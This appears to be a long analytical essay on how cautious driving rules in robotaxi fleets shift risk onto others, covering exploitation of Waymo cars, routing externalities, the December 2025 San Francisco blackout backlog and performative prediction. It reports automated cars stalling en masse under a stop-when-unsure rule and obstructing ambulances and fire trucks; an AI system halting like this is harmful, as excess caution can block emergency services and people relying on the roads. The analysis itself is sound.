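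People in several American cities have used the stopping rule against robotaxis. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that in January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo car by standing near it, punched its windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The car drove off after about six minutes, when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away. A taxi driver would probably have left at once. Waymo called the incident rare.

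The car's caution protected the attacker but left its passengers less safe, although driving off might have injured him or a bystander. Not every passenger objects to the rule. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a Los Angeles rider whose car was surrounded by five people on electric bikes. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet or phone.

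In Denver, one man accounts for about 30 recorded incidents. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he stopped his own car in front of a Waymo, put traffic cones around it and threw eggs at it. Prosecutors filed no criminal charges. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a cone as the sign of an active construction site, which it must not drive through. Activists in San Francisco had already disabled cars by putting cones on their bonnets.

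These cases show that people can exploit a cautious rule, but they are weak evidence for Millard-Ball's crossing game. The pedestrian in that model wants to save a few seconds, whereas the men in San Francisco and Denver gave up their time to hold the car in place. News reports also leave out the thousands of crossings at which nothing happened, so we cannot tell from them how common such behaviour is.

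In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short recordings of ordinary traffic made by Waymo cars on motorways and main roads. They found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven car.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
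| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in front of a Waymo left about 2 metres less room on average than those cutting in front of human drivers, but made fewer of the very tightest cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit a car that will not contest the gap, while others have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly and so feel safe with less room. As support for exploitation, they cite the higher speed of the cars cutting in, which were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. But a driver who is pulling away needs less room, so the speeds may explain part of the difference without any exploitation. The median smallest distance during the lane change, 12.1 metres, is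 also larger than the median gap at entry, which is impossible if both figures measure the same separation.

Earlier research supports the same conclusion but differs on the cause. *Wait or cross?* concerns pedestrians. For drivers, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which people followed automated cars more closely and could exploit them by merging abruptly. One of the studies attributes drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology, not to how the cars drive. In another, only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive, so an average over all drivers would be misleading.

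In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one rider said that other cars "dare to cut in front of" the robotaxi, and another said that in Wuhan it "ends up braking hard all the time". Hard braking also leaves the driver behind less room to stop.

Crash reports suggest that this danger is real but so far small. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Waymo's driverless cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

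In one of the crashes, two other vehicles collided after a Waymo stopped on a motorway. In October 2025, a routing error sent the Waymo, which was not qualified for motorways, onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it safely. A fifth driver, who entered the motorway just over two minutes after the Waymo stopped, swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

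Waymo has since reprogrammed its cars to drive more confidently because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic, a product director explains in electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). SFist's *its not your imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling before a pedestrian has completely cleared the crossing, which is technically against the rules. This supports the claim that caution has drawbacks, but the company cites traffic flow and does not say that pedestrians were taking advantage of the cars.

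The field evidence therefore supports a modest version of the prediction. Some people exploit cautious cars, and drivers seem to leave these cars less room. Nobody has documented the gridlock Millard-Ball imagined, although he set it in 2050, in cities where nearly all cars drive themselves. Engineers can also change how the cars behave once they see how people respond, so what pedestrians learned about the cars in 2023 may no longer be true.

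### Risk compensation

Three of Soni and Fox's participants forced the operator to make an emergency stop. All three said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Researchers call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk when something makes the risk seem smaller.

Risk compensation can reduce the benefit of a safety device without cancelling it. If a device halves the chance of injury each time someone does something risky, but people then take such risks 20 per cent more often, the overall risk is 0.5 × 1.2, or 60 per cent of what it was. The device then prevents 40 per cent of injuries instead of 50. People would have to take such risks twice as often to lose the whole benefit.

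In the 1980s, some cabs in a Munich taxi fleet had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. The rest were otherwise much the same. Over three years and 747 accidents, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had no lower accident rate than the others. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes each cab had, and they found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply. These drivers seem to have offset nearly all of the safety benefit by driving faster, although taxi drivers earn more by hurrying and may not be typical.

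In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that riskier driving had cancelled out the benefits of American car-safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea in 2003 with records of seat-belt use across the United States. They found that higher belt use reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Riskier driving does not appear to cancel out the benefits of automatic emergency braking either, since equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead about half as often in Cicchino's comparison.

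A likely reason for the difference is that a taxi driver can feel better brakes at every corner but notices no difference from a seat belt until a crash. Cars that stop for pedestrians are more like the brakes, because anyone can watch them do it, so we would expect pedestrians to compensate a good deal by taking more risks. Yet Waymo estimates that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI. To cancel that gain, pedestrians' behaviour around the cars would have to become 12.5 times as dangerous as it is now.

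The estimate is the company's own, and it counts only crashes that involve its cars. If someone gets used to robotaxis and then steps out in front of a human driver, the injury appears in the human driver's record. The Versailles experiment makes this seem possible, but it is hard to say how often it happens.

### Two roads

Navigation software influences people more directly, because it directs thousands of drivers at once. Even if each driver gets good advice, all of them may end up worse off. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920, using two roads between the same two towns. The example usually concerns travel time, but it applies equally well to crash risk.

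Suppose every driver on the first road has a risk of 1, however much traffic there is. On the second road, each driver's risk equals the share of all drivers using it. If a tenth of drivers take it, each of them has a risk of 0.1, and if everyone takes it, each has a risk of 1. The second road is never more dangerous than the first, so a driver who cares only about personal risk always chooses it. Everyone therefore ends up on the second road with a risk of 1, the same risk they would have if it didn't exist.

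If a share *x* of the drivers takes the second road, the average risk is

$$R(x)=(1-x)\cdot 1+x\cdot x$$

This is lowest at *x* = ½, where it is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Drivers choosing for themselves miss this result because each one who joins the second road accepts a risk of *x* but also raises the risk of everyone already there, which adds another *x*. Together these add 2*x*, which exceeds the first road's risk of 1 once more than half the drivers have switched, although the driver's own risk stays below 1 until all of them have.

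The better split is hard to maintain because half the drivers face a risk of 1 while the others face only 0.5, so anyone on the first road would gain by switching. A toll on the second road could maintain the split. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when travel time rises linearly with traffic, selfish route choice produces at most four thirds of the lowest possible total travel time on any road network. The same bound holds for risk, and Pigou's two roads reach it.

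Real crash risk is more complicated because heavy traffic brings more cars close together but also slows them down, so there may be more collisions but fewer deaths.

### The people who live on the second road

The limit of four thirds applies only to the risk to drivers. Suppose the second road passes houses and a school, and its traffic puts the people there at a combined risk of 0.4*x*, on the same scale. Their risk doesn't affect any driver's choice, but it changes which split of traffic is best.

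| Drivers on the second road | Drivers' risk | Residents' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 30 per cent | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best share falls from half to 30 per cent. Closing the second road would also be much better than letting everyone choose. Drivers would be no worse off overall, because their selfish choices had already cancelled out the benefit they got from the road. If the residents' risk were *x* or more, no through traffic should use the road.

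Goodall quotes seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about whether it is fair to expose someone to a risk. They include how much the people at risk benefit from it, how much they decide on it themselves, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included in the decision. All three count against exposing residents to rerouted traffic, because they gain nothing from a stranger's shorter trip and a navigation app has no way of asking them.

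In a 2016 simulation of the Los Angeles road network, Jérôme Thai and colleagues modelled some drivers who used routing apps and others who knew little about the smaller roads. As more drivers used apps, average travel time and total distance driven fell, but traffic increased in the towns beside the motorways because drivers took local streets to avoid congestion. The study did not measure injuries, so it shows that exposure to traffic moved but not how many people were hurt.

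In January 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours because apps were sending commuters through them to the nearby George Washington Bridge. A court struck down the restrictions later that year. Closures can also push the traffic into the next town, whose residents can't vote in Leonia.

### Safest-route guidance

An app could recommend the route with the lowest crash risk instead of the fastest one. Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord of Texas A&M University compared the two kinds of route for trips between five urban areas in Texas, using more than 29,000 road segments. They found that taking a route with an 8 per cent shorter travel time could raise the risk of a crash by 23 per cent.

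The values Goodall cites allow a rough estimate of whether the slower route is worth taking. Suppose the slower route takes an hour and covers 60 miles, with 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. The faster route saves 4.8 minutes, worth about $1.06 at $13.30 an hour. If deaths, like crashes, are 23 per cent higher on the faster route, the added risk of death is about 17 in 100 million, which comes to about $1.56 at $9.4 million per death. The slower route is better by only about 50 cents. Counting injuries would increase its advantage, but a passenger in a hurry could easily value the time enough to make the faster route better.

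Safest-route guidance would often help residents too, because motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than local streets, so an app that counted crashes would have less reason to send drivers off them. But this benefit would be a coincidence, because an app that minimises the user's own risk doesn't count the risk to a child walking to school along the route. Such an app gives exactly the advice that puts everyone on Pigou's second road. Its advice can also make its data out of date. A quiet street may have few recorded crashes because few people drive on it, and the app will rate it as safe until it has sent enough drivers there for more crashes to be recorded.

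## When a whole fleet follows the same cautious rule

The cars in a robotaxi fleet all run the same software, so when something unusual happens across a city, they respond in the same way and at the same time. A navigation app may also send thousands of drivers down the same street, but some of them will ignore the advice. One robotaxi waiting two minutes at an intersection does little harm, but hundreds doing so together can block the streets. Engineers call it correlated failure when many parts of a system fail together because they share a cause.

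### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it also sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that the car can safely go, and the car waits until someone answers.

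Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to staff rose well above usual and answers took longer, so some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

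Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The idea that stopping is the safe choice was already common in the industry. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), Cruise described pausing when unsure as integral to its efforts to prevent collisions, and Waymo also said its cars stopped for safety reasons.

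For a single car, the rule is easy to justify. At the official values that Goodall cites, two minutes of one passenger's time are worth 44 cents, or about 47 billionths of a death. Asking for confirmation is therefore worth a two-minute wait if it lowers the risk of a fatal crash by more than about 47 in a billion.

### Waymo's account and the city's

Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, it also counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, using the regulator's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved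 no long stop.

Some accounts overstate the number of stalled cars. The county's transport agency, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure. Both seem to have counted each stop as a separate car. The Voice of San Francisco explains that just over 800 robotaxis entered the area and that some stopped more than once, an average of nearly two stops per car.

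At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that her staff had called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA records that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended the service, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

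Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative had told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Three cars out of 829 is a small number, but the count is a poor measure of the harm when one of them holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Neither side has said whether the delay made the patient worse or let a fire spread, so the outage is clear evidence of obstruction but shows only that injury was possible.

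Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential but released it three weeks later. At the hearing, its representatives apologised but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The supervisors had little power to insist, because the state regulates robotaxis. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the committee heard and filed the matter.

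Waymo was also slow to answer calls outside the blackout. Staff at the city's Traffic Management Center call the company when a car stops where it shouldn't, and records obtained by the magazine Fast Company show that these calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Wilkins (2026) relays this finding in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*. He also describes the emergency department's 31 calls as unanswered, which conflicts with Carroll's testimony that Waymo put her staff on hold.

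### How the backlog grew

By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents, who work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, give advice but do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

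Nobody outside the companies can work out how busy these agents normally are. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven developers of automated vehicles, wrote that they refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. An example therefore needs invented figures. If *c* agents each take *s* minutes per request and λ requests arrive every minute, then once λ exceeds *c*/*s* the backlog after *t* minutes is

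$$B(t)=\left(\lambda-\frac{c}{s}\right)t$$

Seventy agents who each take 2 minutes per request can answer 35 a minute. If 50 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 15 a minute and reaches 300 after 20 minutes. A car that asks for help at that point waits nearly 9 minutes (300/35) before an agent looks at its request. At 34 requests a minute, no lasting backlog would form. Long waits can therefore appear suddenly, which fits Waymo's account of several quiet hours followed by a surge.

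The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 30 a minute, the agents can clear only 5 more a minute than arrive, so they need another hour to work through the 300 waiting.

Staffing that looks generous on an ordinary day offers little protection when one event causes many cars to request help at once. Suppose 30 requests a minute is normal and each car runs into trouble independently of the others. The agents would then expect about 600 requests over 20 minutes, typically give or take about 24. Chance would essentially never produce the surge's 1,000 requests, but a power cut can, because it leaves hundreds of cars facing dark traffic signals at the same time.

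To keep up with 50 requests a minute, the company would need 100 agents, and 30 of them would have little to do on most days. It could keep up without those 30 if it cut requests by 30 per cent. At the hearing, Waymo's product director said that the company studies demand closely and can add agents to match it. Another representative could not say how many staff the company had added for surges.

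Waymo has also tried to reduce the requests. It told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there send requests less often. This should help in the next blackout, but it will not help with a different cause, such as an earthquake that damages roads, unless someone has prepared for that too. If staff mark a region wrongly, every car in it will act on the same mistake.

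Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the outage was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. The cars apparently did what Waymo had designed them to do, but Waymo had designed both the rule and the staffing, which worked together only while few cars needed help.

### How stopped cars block others

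A waiting car also delays whoever is behind it. Suppose a robotaxi waits 8.6 minutes in a single lane where five cars a minute arrive and none can get past. By the time it moves, 43 cars are queued behind it. At 7 metres each, they take up about 300 metres. The queue may well reach back through the next intersection and delay people whose routes don't pass the dark signal.

With one person in each car, the delay adds up to about 193 minutes. At Goodall's values, this costs nearly 100 times as much as the two minutes in the original calculation. This estimate leaves out the time the line takes to clear and values an ambulance passenger's minute the same as anyone else's. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Supervisor Bilal Mahmood describes fire trucks and buses stuck behind the stopped cars.

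Some of the vehicles behind a stopped robotaxi may be robotaxis too, as the legal scholar Smith noticed in images from the outage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, for instance, they may tell a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting for help. The car behind can't act on the advice and may have to send another request.

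Smith also suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain. To see how, suppose that in the earlier example each waiting car causes one further request every 20 minutes, perhaps because another robotaxi cannot get round it. The surge of 50 requests a minute lasts 20 minutes as before, and then the original cause disappears.

| Minutes since the surge began | Backlog without knock-on requests | Backlog with knock-on requests |
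|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 195 |
| 20 (surge ends) | 300 | 515 |
| 30 | 250 | 785 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,230 |

With knock-on requests, the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. The 515 waiting cars cause about 26 requests a minute on top of the normal 30, and the agents can answer only 35. On these figures, the queue can recover by itself only if fewer than 100 cars are waiting when the surge ends, and it passes that number in under six minutes. A real backlog would level off sooner, because a city has a limited number of robotaxis. Still, the example suggests that an operator should act within minutes, by taking cars off the road or letting them proceed without confirmation. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the requests began to surge.

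The company's representative told the hearing that it did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to bring riders safely to their destinations. This was probably the safest choice for each rider, but it kept cars in the blacked-out streets for longer.

According to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers to the city's calls on the first-responder line. The line therefore slows down when many cars are stuck, which is when firefighters need it. A California law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Smith goes further, proposing emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote staff and a minimum standard for the state in which a car may stop.

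### Failures of recognition and effects of caution

Several later incidents looked similar to bystanders but had different causes. Sometimes the software misreads the scene, as it did in the Cruise crash, and better sensors and training can correct that in each car. At other times the software detects the difficulty correctly, and a cautious rule makes the car stop. Fixing that requires a different rule, more staff, or an earlier decision to take the cars off the road.

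On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stood in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. Many people in the area had lost phone service, and Koopman commented that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. Nobody has established that either problem stopped these cars, and a witness said that people were stuck for hours too. Another Waymo car, carrying passengers, drove over a lit firework, which looks like a simple failure of recognition.

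Four days later, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to detect and handle such scenes a functional insufficiency, the same category Koopman had used for the Cruise crash. It asked the developers to meet with the agency by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers.

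Most of the behaviour described in that letter is a failure of recognition. The cars that blocked ambulances may have failed to detect the siren, or they may have detected it and stopped out of caution. The letter gives no counts, so it does not show how much of the interference came from caution.

A broader collection of incidents is similarly mixed. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) reports that CNN reviewed records and videos of hundreds of cases in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews and drove into floodwater. Of the behaviour the article lists, the mass stoppage during the power outage is the clearest effect of caution. Many of the cars were not cautious enough, so the collection as a whole is poor evidence against cautious rules.

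Measures meant to keep robotaxis out of floodwater may cause them to stop and block traffic instead. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software and tightened its weather restrictions, but later paused its service in Atlanta when another car entered a flooded street. On 18 November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in the water and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service there at about 11 am. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) does not establish whether the cars were unable to continue or their software kept them from trying.

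If the software cannot reliably judge water depth, a stricter limit will keep more cars out of floods but also stop more at harmless puddles. The tighter restrictions may therefore have contributed to the November stoppages, although Waymo has not said so. Every car shares the limit, so one rainstorm can stop many of them on the same morning.

The following week, with more storms on the way, Waymo acted earlier. It paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area from 4 am on Monday 23 November, saying that it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reports that the mayor had discussed the forecast with the company and welcomed the decision. A pause prevents the cars from blocking anyone, but it also withdraws every ride at once. Losing those rides probably did little harm that week, because the mayor was already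 urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel. It would do much more harm in a city where many people had given up their own cars and needed to leave in an emergency.

Meanwhile, on 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered Waymo to keep its robotaxis off the state's freeways, citing highway incidents involving emergency vehicles or construction sites. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all its markets. It had already suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area and three other places in late May to reassess how its cars handled construction zones.

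The stated reasons for the order concern how the cars behaved at emergency scenes and roadworks, so the order is weak evidence about excessive caution. But it is itself a cautious rule for a whole fleet, and it may have ripple effects. Trips that would have used a freeway must now use other roads, often local streets, which have higher crash rates. Whether the order prevents injuries overall depends on how well Waymo's cars drive on each kind of road.

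### Liu's argument about repeated preferences

Even on ordinary days, without a blackout, a fleet's shared rule can put slightly more risk on one kind of person on every trip. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu (2018) argues that people overlook this when they discuss imaginary crashes one at a time. If a human driver swerves towards one person instead of another, the next driver may choose differently, but cars with identical code will choose the same way each time.

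Each choice may be defensible, but together the choices place a lasting burden on one group. Liu calls this structural discrimination. He adds that it can arise even when different companies write the code, because learning algorithms with similar goals and limits may independently arrive at the same behaviour.

Suppose 3,000 cars each pass once a day between a pair of motorcyclists like those in the helmet problem, or about 1.1 million passes a year. If the cars stay in the middle of the gap, they seriously injure about 7 riders with helmets and 15 without each year. If they all move towards the helmeted rider, the figures become 10 and 8. Drivers who moved to one side or the other at random would, on average, produce the same result as staying in the middle. The shared preference therefore causes three extra injuries a year among riders with helmets, although it prevents seven among riders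 without them.

This much of Liu's argument is sound, but the contrast with human drivers is weaker than he suggests, because people can share preferences without sharing code. In Krügel and Uhl's experiment, participants on average moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers. A million human drivers who acted that way would also burden the same group repeatedly, though less consistently than a fleet would.

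Liu also thinks such a pattern would be hard to address through the law. A system that openly assigned risk by age or sex would be unlawful, in his view. But a pattern that emerges from many small decisions may reflect no intention to discriminate, and US courts have often required proof of intent. The company can reply that each decision minimised harm, and the injured person sees only one crash, in which nothing may look wrong.

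He then imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes cars steer away from whoever carries it. A manufacturer might first issue it to a few people whom society especially wants to protect, such as Nobel laureates. Others would soon want one too. If everyone had the same device, it would protect nobody, so the makers would introduce ranks, and a car in an unavoidable crash would avoid the higher-ranked person. By that logic, the car might as well aim for the lowest-ranked person. Companies could sell ranks or give them to loyal customers, and governments could use them as rewards and punishments.

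The effect on everyone else is easy to calculate in the extreme case. Suppose a car is certain to hit one person in a crowd and would otherwise hit each with equal probability. If a share *h* of the crowd carries the device, the risk to each of the others is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

The total number of people hit stays the same however many people carry it. If one person in ten does, the risk to everyone else rises by 11 per cent. If half do, that risk doubles, and if nine in ten do, it is ten times as high as before.

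That conclusion depends on the crash being unavoidable. If the car can brake or drive into an empty lane, protecting one person need not endanger another. Liu acknowledges that engineers expect unavoidable crashes to be rare, but replies that they will never disappear. His prediction that the device would spread is conjecture, because it assumes that companies would want to sell such protection, buyers would trust it, and legislators would allow it.

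The California statute that sets the 30-second limit already allows something similar to the device but milder. First responders can order automated vehicles to keep out of an emergency area. The order temporarily protects the area and anyone in it, so it avoids most of what is objectionable in Liu's example. It can still shift risk, because the cars have to drive somewhere else.

The Waymo incidents support only part of Liu's theory. They show that identical software can make hundreds of cars fail together, as he describes, but not that a fleet consistently endangers one kind of person more than others. The people who suffered in the outage were mainly those who happened to be in the blacked-out part of the city that evening, so their burden was temporary, though not small.

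City employees fit the pattern more closely. The staff who phone Waymo about stopped cars bear a small burden again and again, and Carroll complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". Smith even says that they are effectively subsidising the technology. The burden falls on firefighters because the cars stop in the road when they are unsure and somebody has to clear it, even though no programmer gave the cars a preference against firefighters.

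Most of the effect of a bias that programmers wrote by hand comes from copying the same rule to every car, so Liu expects it to be easier to correct than a bias that a learning algorithm develops. A company can change every car's behaviour with one update, as Waymo did for dark signals. But the company has to notice the problem first, and three extra injuries a year among helmeted motorcyclists would be very hard to find in the crash records, unlike hundreds of cars stranded on one evening.

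## Why downstream effects are hard to predict and measure

Engineers can look for a ripple effect in simulation before the cars go on the road, or in crash records afterwards. But most simulations leave out other people's reactions, and most crash records leave out harm that happens without a collision with the car. Even with complete records, engineers would need data from an enormous number of miles to detect an effect as small as three extra injuries a year.

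### Simulated traffic that does not react

The simplest way to test a planner is log replay. The simulator moves every other road user along a recorded path, and the planner controls only the tested car. Suppose the tested car is driving at 50 km/h, with another car 30 metres behind, and makes an emergency stop in 12 metres. The driver in the earlier braking example, who needed a gap of 23 metres, would stop in time. A replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car three seconds later, so the test records a crash that would not have happened. Replay can also hide harm. If the tested car passes a cyclist too closely, the replayed cyclist continues in a straight line, but a real one might swerve into the kerb.

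The planner studies by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues had the same limitation. Both show how a planner divides calculated risk among people who ignore the planner, so neither could have detected people reacting to it.

In a reactive simulation, a model controls each of the other road users and responds to what the tested car does. Older simulators such as SUMO use hand-written rules for following the car ahead, while newer ones learn from recordings of real traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the models with the best scores for predicting where road users will go can still drive unsafely or unrealistically when they control simulated traffic.

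The best-known test of simulator realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each simulator receives the recorded start of a real traffic scene and generates many possible versions of the next eight seconds. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the test turns these versions into histograms of features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, then measures how probable the recorded outcome is under them. A weighted average of the results gives a score between 0 and 1.

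*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that simulated vehicles that keep a constant speed and direction score 0.40 on the 2025 version of the test. An established learned model, TrafficBots V1.5, scores 0.70. The paper's own model scores 0.71, which is below the top of the leaderboard. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.65 for SUMO on the 2024 version, which is not strictly comparable because the organisers change the measurements and weights each year.

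These scores are weaker evidence of realistic reactions than they might seem. The model that scored 0.71 used open-loop sampling, laying out movements in advance instead of updating them step by step. Its developers think this is why it lost points for collisions and leaving the road. Running red lights has a weight of only 0.05 in the 2025 score, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so a simulator could get this badly wrong and still score well. The test also compares simulated traffic with what people did in ordinary scenes, so it cannot show whether simulated drivers would react realistically to something new, such as forty robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights.

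### When the model changes what it predicts

A simulator or planner that learns from recordings reflects how people behaved before its release. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the outcomes they predict. They define the performative risk of a model with settings θ as

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

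Here *D*(θ) is the range of situations that arise once the model is in use, *Z* is one of those situations, and ℓ is the loss, which for a planner could be harm. In ordinary machine learning, *D* stays the same whatever the model does.

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

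$$\theta_{S}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Developers who retrain a stable model on new recordings will get the same model back. They may conclude that it is the best one, but a stable model can be much worse than an optimal one.

Suppose a planner has a caution setting *c* between 0 and 1, and *p* pedestrians per kilometre step out in front of the car. Caution removes a share *c* of the harm that each of them would suffer, but the extra braking adds harm of *c*²/2 through crashes from behind. The harm per kilometre, in arbitrary units, is

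$$p\,(1-c)+\frac{c^2}{2}$$

If *p* is fixed, the best caution setting is *c* = *p*. But pedestrians learn how the car behaves, and *p* rises to 0.3 + 0.25*c*. The developers first train on recordings made with no caution (*c* = 0), when *p* and the harm were both 0.300, and they retrain after each release.

| Release | *p* in the recordings | Caution chosen | Harm expected | *p* after release | Actual harm |
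|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.305 | 0.394 | 0.316 |
| Eventually | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.320 |

The developers expect the first release to reduce harm by 15 per cent, but harm rises slightly, and retraining raises it further. Once the model is stable, they estimate from their data that removing all caution would raise harm from 0.320 to 0.400, because the recordings now contain more people stepping out. If they removed it and pedestrians went back to their old habits, harm would fall to 0.300. The optimal setting is 0.1, with harm of just under 0.298, but retraining never reaches it.

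Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough, which in this example means that *p* rises by less than 1 for each unit of caution. They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when reactions are weak, so the problem may be minor in practice. To find out, developers would have to keep each of several settings on the road long enough for people to adapt to it. There is still little evidence on how pedestrians adapt to robotaxis.

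### Deaths are too rare to count

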